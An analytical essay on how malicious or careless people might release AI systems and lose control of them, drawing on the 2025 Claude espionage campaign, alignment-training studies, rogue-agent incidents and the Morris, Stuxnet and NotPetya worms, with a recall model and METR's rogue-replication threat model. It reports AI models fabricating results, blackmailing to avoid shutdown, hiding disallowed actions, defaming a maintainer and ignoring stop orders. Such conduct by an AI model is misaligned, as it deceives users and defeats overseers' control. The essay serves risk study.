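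An AI's unreliability has already caused problems in a real operation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude to try to break into the computers of roughly 30 organizations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen credentials and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work and approving the attack. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

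Claude also misled the people it was working for. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. SC Media, a computer security trade publication, pointed out the tension between these fabrications and the figure of 80 to 90%. Claude's work is certainly worth less if someone has to check whether the results are real.

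Harmful training does not explain this, because the operators had not retrained Claude. They pretended to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that looked innocent on their own. By Anthropic's account, they also kept their approval points throughout, so Claude was unreliable but did not disobey them. They lost control when Anthropic banned their accounts.

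Honest users have similar problems. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tests its recent GPT-6.2 models for misleading users about obstacles, bypassing explicit denials and exceeding their permissions. A malicious actor would therefore face similar unreliability even if his purposes were innocent.

A criminal who trains an AI to do harm may be less able than an AI company to check whether it obeys him. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists recent attempts by Claude and other AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, also expects it to become harder to catch problems by reading what models write, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's response is to have a research team inspect a model's internal activity directly, but most criminal gangs would have to rely on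 what the system tells them.

### Training for loyalty

A more careful malicious actor would try to train an AI that is loyal to him, rather than accept whatever character his data produced. Anthropic's research on training Claude to behave well is the best guide to how hard that might be.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes older Claude models that, in fictional tests, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down or to reach a goal. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

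Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on examples much less like the test, in which users faced the dilemmas and Claude advised them what to do. This training matched the best result from near-copies of the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

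Even so, the models did not fully adopt the character. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These experiments were about good behaviour, and loyalty to a criminal might be easier or harder to teach. If models learn loyalty the same way, training one on examples of obedience would leave it unpredictable in situations the examples did not cover, and a long criminal scheme would probably produce many of those. Teaching the reasons for loyalty might work better in new situations, but it would take skilled people, a large amount of well-written text and tests the trainer could trust. Anthropic has all of these and still cannot rule out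 that its models would take harmful actions on their own.

So making an AI harmful does not reduce its maker's control by a fixed amount. A malicious actor who uses a model that merely complies with requests, and who approves each important step as the spies did, seems to lose very little control. One who trains a capable model on purely malicious examples may get hostility he didn't ask for, though he can probably remove it if he notices. He is most likely to lose control if he rewards results carelessly and then lets the system run unsupervised, and an honest business that did the same would take much the same risk.

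## Who would release such a system, and could they get one?

An honest business can lose control of an AI through carelessness, but others might build a malevolent one on purpose. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, list eleven kinds of people and organizations that might do so, including armies, governments, corporations seeking a monopoly, doomsday cults, depressed people who want to die, and AI safety researchers who want to keep their jobs. They do not estimate how many of each exist or how likely they are to try. The people on the list would also react very differently to an escape, since an extortionist would lose his income if his AI stopped answering him, while a cult that wanted the world to end might welcome it.

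Two questions help to sort them. Does the actor want to keep control of the system, and does he want to survive?

| Actor | Wants to keep control? | Wants to survive? | If the system escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Yes, but may want some distance from it | Yes | The scheme fails |
| States | Yes | Yes | The state may become a victim |
| Terrorists with political aims | Yes | The group does, even if the attacker doesn't | They may destroy the people they fight for |
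| People who want humanity destroyed | Only until destruction is certain | No | The scheme may still succeed |
| People who want AI to replace humanity | No | Varies | This may be what they wanted |
| Careless experimenters | They assume they have it | Yes | They may not notice |

These are typical answers, and some people fit more than one row.

### Criminals, states and political terrorists

Most people who do harm need the world to go on existing. The philosopher Émile Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Torres applies the same reasoning to North Korea. Its leaders may dream of world domination, but an all-out nuclear exchange could cause a nuclear winter, and the failed harvests would make large territories harder to control. Even suicide bombers usually want their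 own group to survive, as Torres (2016) notes in *Agential Risks*.

People like these would avoid a system they expected to escape, so the danger is that they misjudge it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify the ways someone could deploy an AI that humanity can neither stop nor survive. In one, which they call voluntary deployment, the developers release it by choice. One of their examples, almost the same as Russell's Dr. Evil, is a military or terrorist organization that builds such a system with the "misguided hope of controlling it" to threaten its enemies. They also imagine a military or terrorist group in a race to build powerful AI that deploys its system in desperation to overthrow its competitors by force. A state that is losing may therefore give less weight to keeping control.

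Torres had described the same kind of mistake three years before Russell's book came out. A rogue state that wants power through nuclear weapons has to work out how many missiles would force other governments to submit without causing a nuclear winter. Torres thinks the question applies to AI weapons too. It seems harder to answer for AI, because a state can count its missiles, but there is no agreed measure of how much freedom an AI can have before its owner loses control of it.

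Criminals have their own reason to supervise their AI agents less closely. Pistono and Yampolskiy expect them to develop "proxy systems to avoid risk and responsibility". A thief who logs in every hour to approve his agent's next step leaves a trail for the police, and he leaves much less of one if he gives the agent a goal and stays away for a month. He still wants the money and the ability to call the agent off, but fear of prison pushes him towards the arrangement in which he is most likely to lose control.

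### People who would accept losing control

According to Torres, a person who wants human extinction has to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning that he wants everyone else to die too. In 2016 Torres knew of no notable group that had been both. For example, the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 expected to board an alien spacecraft and didn't attack anyone else.

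The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a more common example. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 12 people by Torres's count, or 13 according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), and sickened thousands. The cult hoped to bring on a third world war, and taught that people with great karma and those under its protection would survive it. By the test in the table, then, Aum wanted to live, and a weapon that also killed the believers would have been a failure by its own doctrine. Sarin also doesn't copy itself, so we can infer little from the cult's choice of weapon about whether it would have released something it could not call back.

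Lone individuals are probably the greater worry. Torres thinks that people with private grudges may be the most numerous type of potential destroyer, and they do not have to persuade a group. Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* makes a similar argument about "genocidal humans". He writes that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the necessary skill and means to build one with the explicit goal of destroying humanity. He mentions hatred, conspiracy theories, cults and psychotic episodes as possible causes. Such people are fairly rare and have generally lacked the means to cause a catastrophe, but one or a few would be enough if a workable recipe and the hardware to use it became publicly available.

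The closest recent case to this kind of motive is the car bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The bomber, Guy Bartkus, aged 25, killed himself, injured others and wrecked the building. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, he believed that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that non-existence is best. Records from an AI chat application show that almost four months before the attack he had researched how to make powerful explosions. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, report that the discussion there centred on how to create the most powerful blast.

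Judging by the published accounts, the AI played a small part in the attack. They don't mention whether its answers were correct or whether Bartkus used them. He also needed chemicals and practice. Prosecutors alleged that a man who shared his views shipped him about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient, and relatives told investigators that the two men had been "running experiments" in the garage. The Justice Department called the attack a suicide bombing, but Ding and colleagues reported that investigators had not said whether he intended to kill himself. He attacked one clinic, which is far short of trying to kill everyone. Still, a man who thought that people should not exist did turn to an AI for help with violence. He used it to look up information, much as he might have used a library, so there was nothing for him to lose control of.

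Someone who wanted everybody dead would need to control his AI as much as any other operator, and could do without an off switch only once the killing was certain to succeed. Torres observes that a person whose only moral aim is to minimize suffering would choose a weapon likely to kill everyone over one that left survivors in misery. An AI that escaped such a person's control and pursued its own aims might keep people alive in conditions he would consider worse than death.

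People who would like AI to replace humanity might not even want that much control. Hendrycks and colleagues quote several prominent figures in the field who seem relaxed about the prospect of replacement. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has described AIs as humanity's rightful heirs, and Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, has said that "we should not resist succession". Neither statement is a plan to release anything, and a person can think that machines will eventually take over and still want it to happen slowly and with everyone's agreement. This group is worth watching because a few people with such views could work on the most capable systems in the world, while no doomsday cult has that access.

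Critch and Krueger describe two other reasons a developer might release such a system. The developer may not care whether humanity survives, and may pursue another goal that happens to cause its extinction. Or the developer may be a decent person convinced by bad moral arguments, possibly ones an AI produced. Hendrycks and colleagues think that some well-meaning people will grow attached to chatbots and demand that companies set them free.

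Nobody has a good count of the people who would release a dangerous AI on purpose, so the safest assumption is probably that there are some, but very few. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population. This doesn't help much, because 3% of eight billion is 240 million people, nearly all of whom will never try to kill anyone.

### Careless experimenters

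One month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into ChaosGPT, an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". Hendrycks and colleagues report that the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets to try to influence people. It could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. Whoever set it up may have meant it as a stunt. But someone could give the same instructions to a far more capable agent today, and the agent's actions would not depend on whether that person was joking.

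An agent called MJ Rathbun did harm in February 2026, though on a far smaller scale. It had offered code to Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the code, the agent published a defamatory article of roughly 1,100 words about him. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he gave the agent very little guidance, and neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down.

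Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent published its hit piece eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which it worked day and night at regular intervals, and he takes this as good evidence that it was acting on its own. The rest of the account depends on the word of the operator, who is anonymous and has a reason to play down his role. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the hit piece came out, when he could presumably have stopped it at any time, so this was more a case of neglect than of losing control.

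In May 2026, another hobbyist set an agent to scan DN42, a network that enthusiasts run for practice, and gave it access to a cloud account with no spending limit. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five large machines for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The operator's bill reached $6,531 within 24 hours. Amazon later reduced it to $1,894, and he asked the community for donations.

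Neither hobbyist was a malicious actor, as far as anyone knows. They matter here because Torres expects that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would want to cause one. Malicious actors can be careless too. Torres gives the example of a doomsday cult that accidentally releases a deadly pathogen while it is still preparing.

### Four ways to get a system

Training a leading model from scratch gives a malicious actor the most freedom, because he chooses the data and the objective and can at least try to build the loyal AI he wants. But Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Only rich states and very large companies can pay that much.

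Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training. The published weights of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Gaining access to a closed model's weights is the hard part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND Corporation report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), describes 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and concludes that protecting them from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. For now, theft is therefore mainly an option for states, or for an insider who helps one.

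Someone who steals a model gets its faults along with its abilities. Critch and Krueger consider a case where hackers, soldiers or terrorists seize a dangerous system from developers who were still studying its risks, then deploy it, perhaps without knowing that it is misaligned. The developers' test results would be very useful to the thief, but they are not in the weights. A stolen model may also refuse to work for the thief until it is retrained, and Anthropic intends Claude to refuse in this situation.

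Misusing a hosted model is the easiest route. The customer needs no hardware, and he gets a better model than he could download. But the company can watch what he does and cut him off, as Anthropic did to the spies who used Claude in 2025. Customers can make monitoring harder. Even for a hobby project, MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything he was doing.

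Using a hosted model also limits what can go wrong, because the company hosting it can block the account even if the agent stops obeying its operator. An irreversible release would probably require a copy of the weights. For a malicious actor without a state's resources, the only practical choice would then be an open-weight model.

Pistono and Yampolskiy warned in 2016 that wide distribution of AI code might let people with little technical skill convert a safe product into a malevolent one. But they also saw reasons to favor open code, because more people look for faults in it and fix them, and because a closed project lets a malevolent group work without outside scrutiny. The argument about fixing faults is good for ordinary software but weaker for a model that a criminal has downloaded and retrained, because a repair reaches only those who install it, and he has no reason to.

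### How far open models lag behind

This route involves a delay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the capabilities of AI models, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its index, the gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, the non-profit organization behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

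Sebastian Raschka, a language-model researcher and engineer, used a different method in December 2026. For each major open-weight model since May 2024, he found the first closed model that had scored at least as well and counted the days between the two releases. Most delays were between two and six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The delay was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after Anthropic released it. Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead again by 3 December, with a score of 368 against 337.

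These figures may make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it would perform on new problems, which are mostly the kind a criminal would have.

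Hardware adds to the delay. Mozilla's comparison used models that companies run in data centres. Few people who download the largest ones can run them at home, and the configuration for serving Kimi K3 calls for 64 or more specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. A gang could rent a larger machine, but then it would again have to worry about a cloud company.

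For some crimes an older or smaller model is good enough. When a software maker publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update, anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. An attacker then needs only a model that can produce a working attack before users update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce.

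### Taking dangerous abilities out of open models

Any lasting protection in an open-weight model has to be in the weights, but refusals are too easy to train away. OpenAI therefore tried to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do with its own open model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. The researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on security challenges in a coding environment.

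The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

Few criminals could retrain a model as well as OpenAI's own staff, so this was a demanding test. But it measured whether gpt-oss would add much to the dangers that already existed in mid-2025, and that comparison is now out of date. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so those of late 2026 are much more capable than o3. A developer who repeats the test with a newer model may find that it adds more danger.

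Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then attacked the models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models with protections added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

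Even in that experiment, filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents, or has an agent that can find them, gets around much of the protection. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out more of what its developers had filtered out.

Moonshot applied the idea to a leading model by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering removed 9.5 points of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made, or about a sixth.

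The two results do not really conflict. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous comes from a fairly narrow set of texts, and a developer can leave most of them out of the training data. Hacking draws on a general understanding of how programs work and fail, which a model also needs to program well. Filtering therefore seems more promising against biological weapons than against cybercrime. That would still be useful, since biological weapons could kill far more people, but it would leave criminals with much of what they want.

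### Who has both motive and means?

States and criminals already have the motive and the means to release such a system. A rich state can train a model, try to steal one, or use one on the market, as at least one state-backed group of spies did with Claude. The possible harms include espionage and simultaneous attacks on many organizations. Criminals can afford to use open-weight models for fraud, extortion and break-ins, and the Firefox experiment suggests that attackers can do a lot with a few thousand dollars. Both groups want to keep control, so if they lose it, the most likely reasons are haste, carelessness, or keeping their distance from the system to avoid being caught.

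Political terrorists and people who want humanity destroyed can download the same models, but their main obstacles have usually been physical. Bartkus needed chemicals more than a better chatbot, and Aum had to make its sarin and carry it onto trains. AI may increase the number of people who can plan a bomb or chemical attack with tens or perhaps thousands of victims. Biological weapons are the main uncertainty, because a pathogen that spreads does not need a large stockpile, and the evidence on how much a retrained model would help is already out of date.

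Careless experimenters can cause small harms but have no motive to cause large ones. Among people who want AI to replace humanity, the few who work with the most capable models are best placed to act, but there is no public evidence that any of them intends to release an unsafe system.

Any of these people would need a system that could keep running without its operator's accounts, money and machines to cause a catastrophe like the one Russell fears. None of the agents in these cases could do that. ChaosGPT depended on OpenAI's model, MJ Rathbun depended on several companies' models and on a man who eventually stopped it, and the agent that scanned DN42 depended on a cloud account that somebody had to pay for.

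## How do people lose control of what they release?

An agent that runs on its owner's account stops when he closes the account. Once copies of it run on other people's machines, he can direct them only if they receive his commands and act on them. People have released programs that spread to other people's machines since the 1980s, and some lost control of them even though the programs had no intelligence.

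### Four mechanisms

An owner can lose control by asking for the wrong thing, as King Midas did. He gives the system a goal as a proxy for the result he wants, and the system keeps pursuing that goal even when the two differ. Ordinary software also follows bad rules, but it only repeats the steps its author wrote. A system must be able to plan to invent new steps towards a bad goal or, as Russell expects, to defend that goal against its owner.

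A system can also spread past its target, even if it has no intelligence. Its author can't list every machine he wants to reach, so he has it choose machines by a simpler test, such as whether a computer shares a network with the last one it reached. Some machines that pass belong to people he never meant to hit, and the system can spread from those machines through connections he doesn't know about.

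A command to stop may never reach a copy of the software, because someone has blocked the owner's server or the copy is on a computer with no internet connection. It may also reach a copy that is faulty or has no code for stopping. Ordinary software has all these problems, but only an intelligent system could understand the command, work out that obeying would prevent it from finishing its task, and refuse for that reason.

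Finally, somebody else may take over the system. Releasing a program gives copies to its victims and anyone they share it with. Any of them can study a copy, change its target or the address it receives commands from, and release a new version that the original owner doesn't control. This happens with ordinary software too, but an outsider might be able to redirect an AI just by talking to it, without rewriting anything.

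### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself to other machines. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to show how poor the security of these networks was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

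Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris made the worm check for an existing copy first. But an administrator could then keep the worm out by programming a computer to report that it already had a copy. Morris therefore had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven, and he underestimated how often it would return to the same machine. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) mentions a computer at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 attempts in a single night. If every attempt had got in, about 32 of them would have left an extra copy.

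Spafford describes the rule a little differently. In his account, one copy in seven became "immortal" and never looked for others, which was probably the main cause of the overload. The overload also made itself worse, because two copies on a busy machine could fail to detect each other and both keep running.

Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected, and contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 the next morning the friend anonymously posted instructions for stopping it. Spafford reports that the message took well over 24 hours to get through because the worm had already clogged machines and networks. Some sites had also disconnected themselves as a precaution, which made it harder for warnings and repairs to reach them.

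Nobody made an official count of the worm's damage. According to GAO (1989), the auditing arm of the US Congress, the press estimated that 6,000 computers were infected by extrapolating from a guess about the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and estimated the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The losses were mostly computing and staff time. The worm destroyed no files, and within two days experts had removed it from most sites.

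Morris overloaded the computers by accident. He gained nothing from it, and it exposed a worm he had tried to hide. The overload happened because he had made the worm hard for other people to stop. Copies that ignored fake stop signals would also ignore real ones, so neither he nor the administrators could stop the worm that way. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to break into the computers but not that he intended the damage.

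### Stuxnet

The people who made Stuxnet had far more skill and a much narrower purpose. They wanted to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, by interfering with their pressure and speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) concludes that they could have wrecked the plant at once but chose to wear the machines out gradually and baffle the engineers. Langner considers US agencies the obvious suspects.

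The computers that Stuxnet's makers needed to reach were probably not on the internet. An early version could spread only inside the project files that engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers. Later versions copied themselves through USB sticks and local networks. The security company Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organizations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identifies most of them as firms that build industrial control systems, which would have made them a good route into the target plant.

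By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with the Stuxnet worm in more than 155 countries, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Kaspersky traces the widest spread to one infection in March 2010 at Behpajooh, an engineering company. A month later the worm spread from there to a company that was most likely Iran's largest steelmaker, which had dozens of business partners. By July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

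An earlier version had also infected Behpajooh in 2009, and one almost identical to the March version infected it in May 2010. Neither spread much. Symantec warns that it recovered only a small share of the copies, so the contrast may partly reflect which ones it found. Still, it seems the same worm could die out or spread worldwide depending on whose network it reached next, and its makers could not have learned that from their own code.

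Grooten (2014) reports in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* that every Stuxnet infection began outside the plant, contrary to the popular story that the worm escaped from Natanz through a programming error. Kaspersky nevertheless blames errors or design flaws for the wider spread and writes that the attackers "lost control of the worm".

Langner disagrees, arguing that the attackers must have expected the worm to reach bystanders and accepted this. The worm moved only between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB sticks, and never tried random internet addresses. Contractors carried it to their other clients, some of whom had private links abroad. It also sent the name and address of each infected machine back to the attackers. Langner has the better evidence, but it shows only that the attackers expected some spread, and they may still have been surprised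 that the worm reached 155 countries.

Stuxnet altered only controllers that matched its target, so most bystanders just had to remove it. The attackers probably lost more, because the worm's spread beyond its target led to its discovery in the summer of 2010.

Stuxnet's attackers could not have called the attack off either. Symantec lists a function that uninstalls the worm from a Windows computer, but Langner found nothing that could disable the code already on a controller. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the attackers' servers. They could no longer monitor or modify the campaign, but Stuxnet continued without them, as they had designed it to do.

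### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, businesses across Ukraine found their files encrypted and a ransom demand on their screens. ESET (2017), a security company, found that the attackers had got into the update server of M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, and sent out the malware as an automatic update. The ransom demand was a pretence, since the attackers had changed the code so that nobody, including them, could recover the disks. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case study from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, reports that a week later they had collected only about $10,000.

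Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attacks. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* says the main targets were Ukrainian finance, energy and government, but the malware also hit Russian businesses. Russia denied responsibility and, according to Fortune (2018), cited the infected Russian computers in its defence.

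NotPetya could spread by itself only inside an organization's network. ESET found that one of its three methods, a Windows exploit called EternalBlue, attacked only local addresses. But a multinational's internal network crosses borders, and the victims outside Ukraine had private connections to branches or business partners there.

NotPetya infected about 200,000 computers worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). The shipping company Maersk alone spent up to $300 million on recovery. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports losses of nearly $1 billion at three other victims. One was a hospital system in Pennsylvania, whose doctors lost their cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week. CCDCOE estimates the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, and Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian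 military operation* (2018) estimates that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If both estimates are roughly right and measure the same thing, about $2 billion of the damage was outside Ukraine.

ESET thinks the attackers underestimated how far the malware could spread. *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia* (Sobczak, 2018) quotes a White House statement that called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate." The malware's restriction to internal networks suggests that the attackers wanted some limit. But ESET also reports that earlier in 2017 the same group had used private connections from a Ukrainian software company to get into several financial institutions. They therefore knew that one company's network can lead into another's. They were probably indifferent to harm to foreigners, and the infections in Russia suggest that they also misjudged how far the malware would spread.

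NotPetya also reused a good deal of other people's work. It took its code for hijacking a computer's start-up from Petya, an existing ransomware program, and stole passwords with a cut-down version of the tool Mimikatz. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the flaw EternalBlue exploited became public through a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency. The WannaCry ransomware had used the same exploit before NotPetya did. Because of the leak, secrets the agency had never chosen to release ended up in a weapon that disabled American hospitals.

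### A model of growth and recall

A simple model shows how much an owner needs from a recall order. Suppose that each copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, that defenders remove copies at a rate *d*, and that the owner's order removes them at a further rate *r*. If he starts with *N*₀ copies, then after *t* days there are about

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^((*b* − *d* − *r*)*t*).

Take 100 copies, with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.3.

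| Recall rate *r*, per day | Net growth, per day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no recall) | 0.2 | About 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | About 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | About 5 |

To shrink the population, the owner needs a recall rate above *b* − *d*, which is 0.2 here. A weaker recall only slows the growth. Even at a rate of 0.3, waiting ten days to give the order lets the population grow to about 740 copies. It is then back at 100 on day 30, whereas an immediate order would have reduced it to 5.

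A single copy that ignores the order becomes about 400 copies on average in the same 30 days. With these rates, there is a 60% chance that defenders remove it and all its descendants. When they fail, there are about 1,000 copies on average. If ten copies ignore the order, the chance that defenders remove all ten and their descendants is only 0.6%.

If 99 of the 100 copies obey a strong recall and one doesn't, a month later there are about five obedient copies left and, on average, 400 disobedient ones. This happens without any copy learning to disobey, because the recall removes obedient copies while the disobedient one multiplies.

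The model leaves a lot out, including that real growth slows as vulnerable machines run out. Stuxnet's uneven spread also suggests that *b* depends as much on the victims' networks as on the program.

### What an adaptive AI would change

An ordinary worm has a fixed list of ways into a machine. The Morris worm had four, and once a site's administrators had closed them all, it could no longer spread there. An AI that could find new flaws might raise *b* again after every repair.

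An AI model's size, however, makes it harder to spread. The program that the Morris worm first planted on a new machine was 99 lines long. The weights of Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Few computers could run them, and the owners of those computers tend to notice what they are charged for. A smaller model would fit on more computers but would probably be worse at breaking into them. The copies could instead be small programs that send requests to one large model elsewhere. That would allow a high *b*, but whoever runs the large model could cut them all off at once.

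Defenders remove malware by learning to recognize it. An AI could lower *d* by rewriting its own code, or by noticing an investigation and moving elsewhere. But it would use enough computing power to be conspicuous, and the defenders would have AI too. Experiments with AI worms have only begun to measure these rates.

An AI could be easier or harder to recall than a worm. Morris feared that other people would fake a signal telling his worm to stand down, so he made it sometimes ignore that signal. A modern author can make his copies accept only orders that carry his digital signature, and an obedient AI might look for its owner's instructions by another route if the usual one failed. But an AI with a fixed goal may have a reason to avoid an order to stand down.

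Copies of one model would also tend to react alike to a command to stop, since they share the same weights. Nearly all of them might stop, or nearly none, rather than all but one in a hundred. The owner could get some idea of which to expect by testing a single copy before the release, though copies that had been running for weeks in different places might no longer behave like the one he tested.

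### Limits that competent owners build in

A careful owner can build in limits that work without any message from him, so he need not rely on a recall order. The later versions of Stuxnet, for example, had a built-in date, 24 June 2012, after which they stopped infecting machines. If all the copies in the model expired on day 10, there would never be more than about 740 of them.

Stuxnet had other limits. Symantec found that it deleted itself from a USB stick after the third infection, and its sabotage code acted only on controllers like those at Natanz. The USB limit alone could not stop the worm's growth, because the number of copies keeps rising as long as each copy leaves more than one successor. The expiry date came almost two years after the worm's discovery. The narrow targeting helped most, because the attackers still largely controlled what the worm did after they had lost control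 of where it spread.

This is a serious counterexample to Russell's argument. A skilled actor with a precise aim released something they could not recall, and it did little harm to bystanders. There may be many more cases like this, because malware that stays within its limits seldom becomes famous. According to Kaspersky's infection logs, even Stuxnet never left two of the five organizations where it started.

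Limits on how an attack spreads can also hinder it, so people under pressure loosen them. Morris weakened his worm's check for existing copies because he feared administrators would exploit it. Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers added new ways for it to spread because they had lost physical contact with whoever used to carry it in.

Built-in limits would be less reliable with an AI. An expiry date in the surrounding software works only if the AI cannot edit that software, and anyone who seizes a copy can delete the date. Stuxnet's targeting was narrow because its makers knew in detail which controllers the plant used and how it configured them. People often release an adaptive agent because they lack that knowledge and want the agent to find targets for them.

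## What have experiments and incidents with AI shown so far?

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, described how AI agents might come to operate outside anyone's control. In its "rogue replication threat model", the agents get hold of model weights, earn or steal money, spend it on computing power, run more copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, but gave the threat lower priority than others.

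Researchers have since tested several of these steps, usually handling the rest themselves. A malicious actor could also handle some of them. He already has the weights, he can pay for the first machines, and he can release his agents so that they don't have to escape. The main questions in his case are whether the copies can keep spreading without his help and whether they stop when he wants them to.

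### Copying on command

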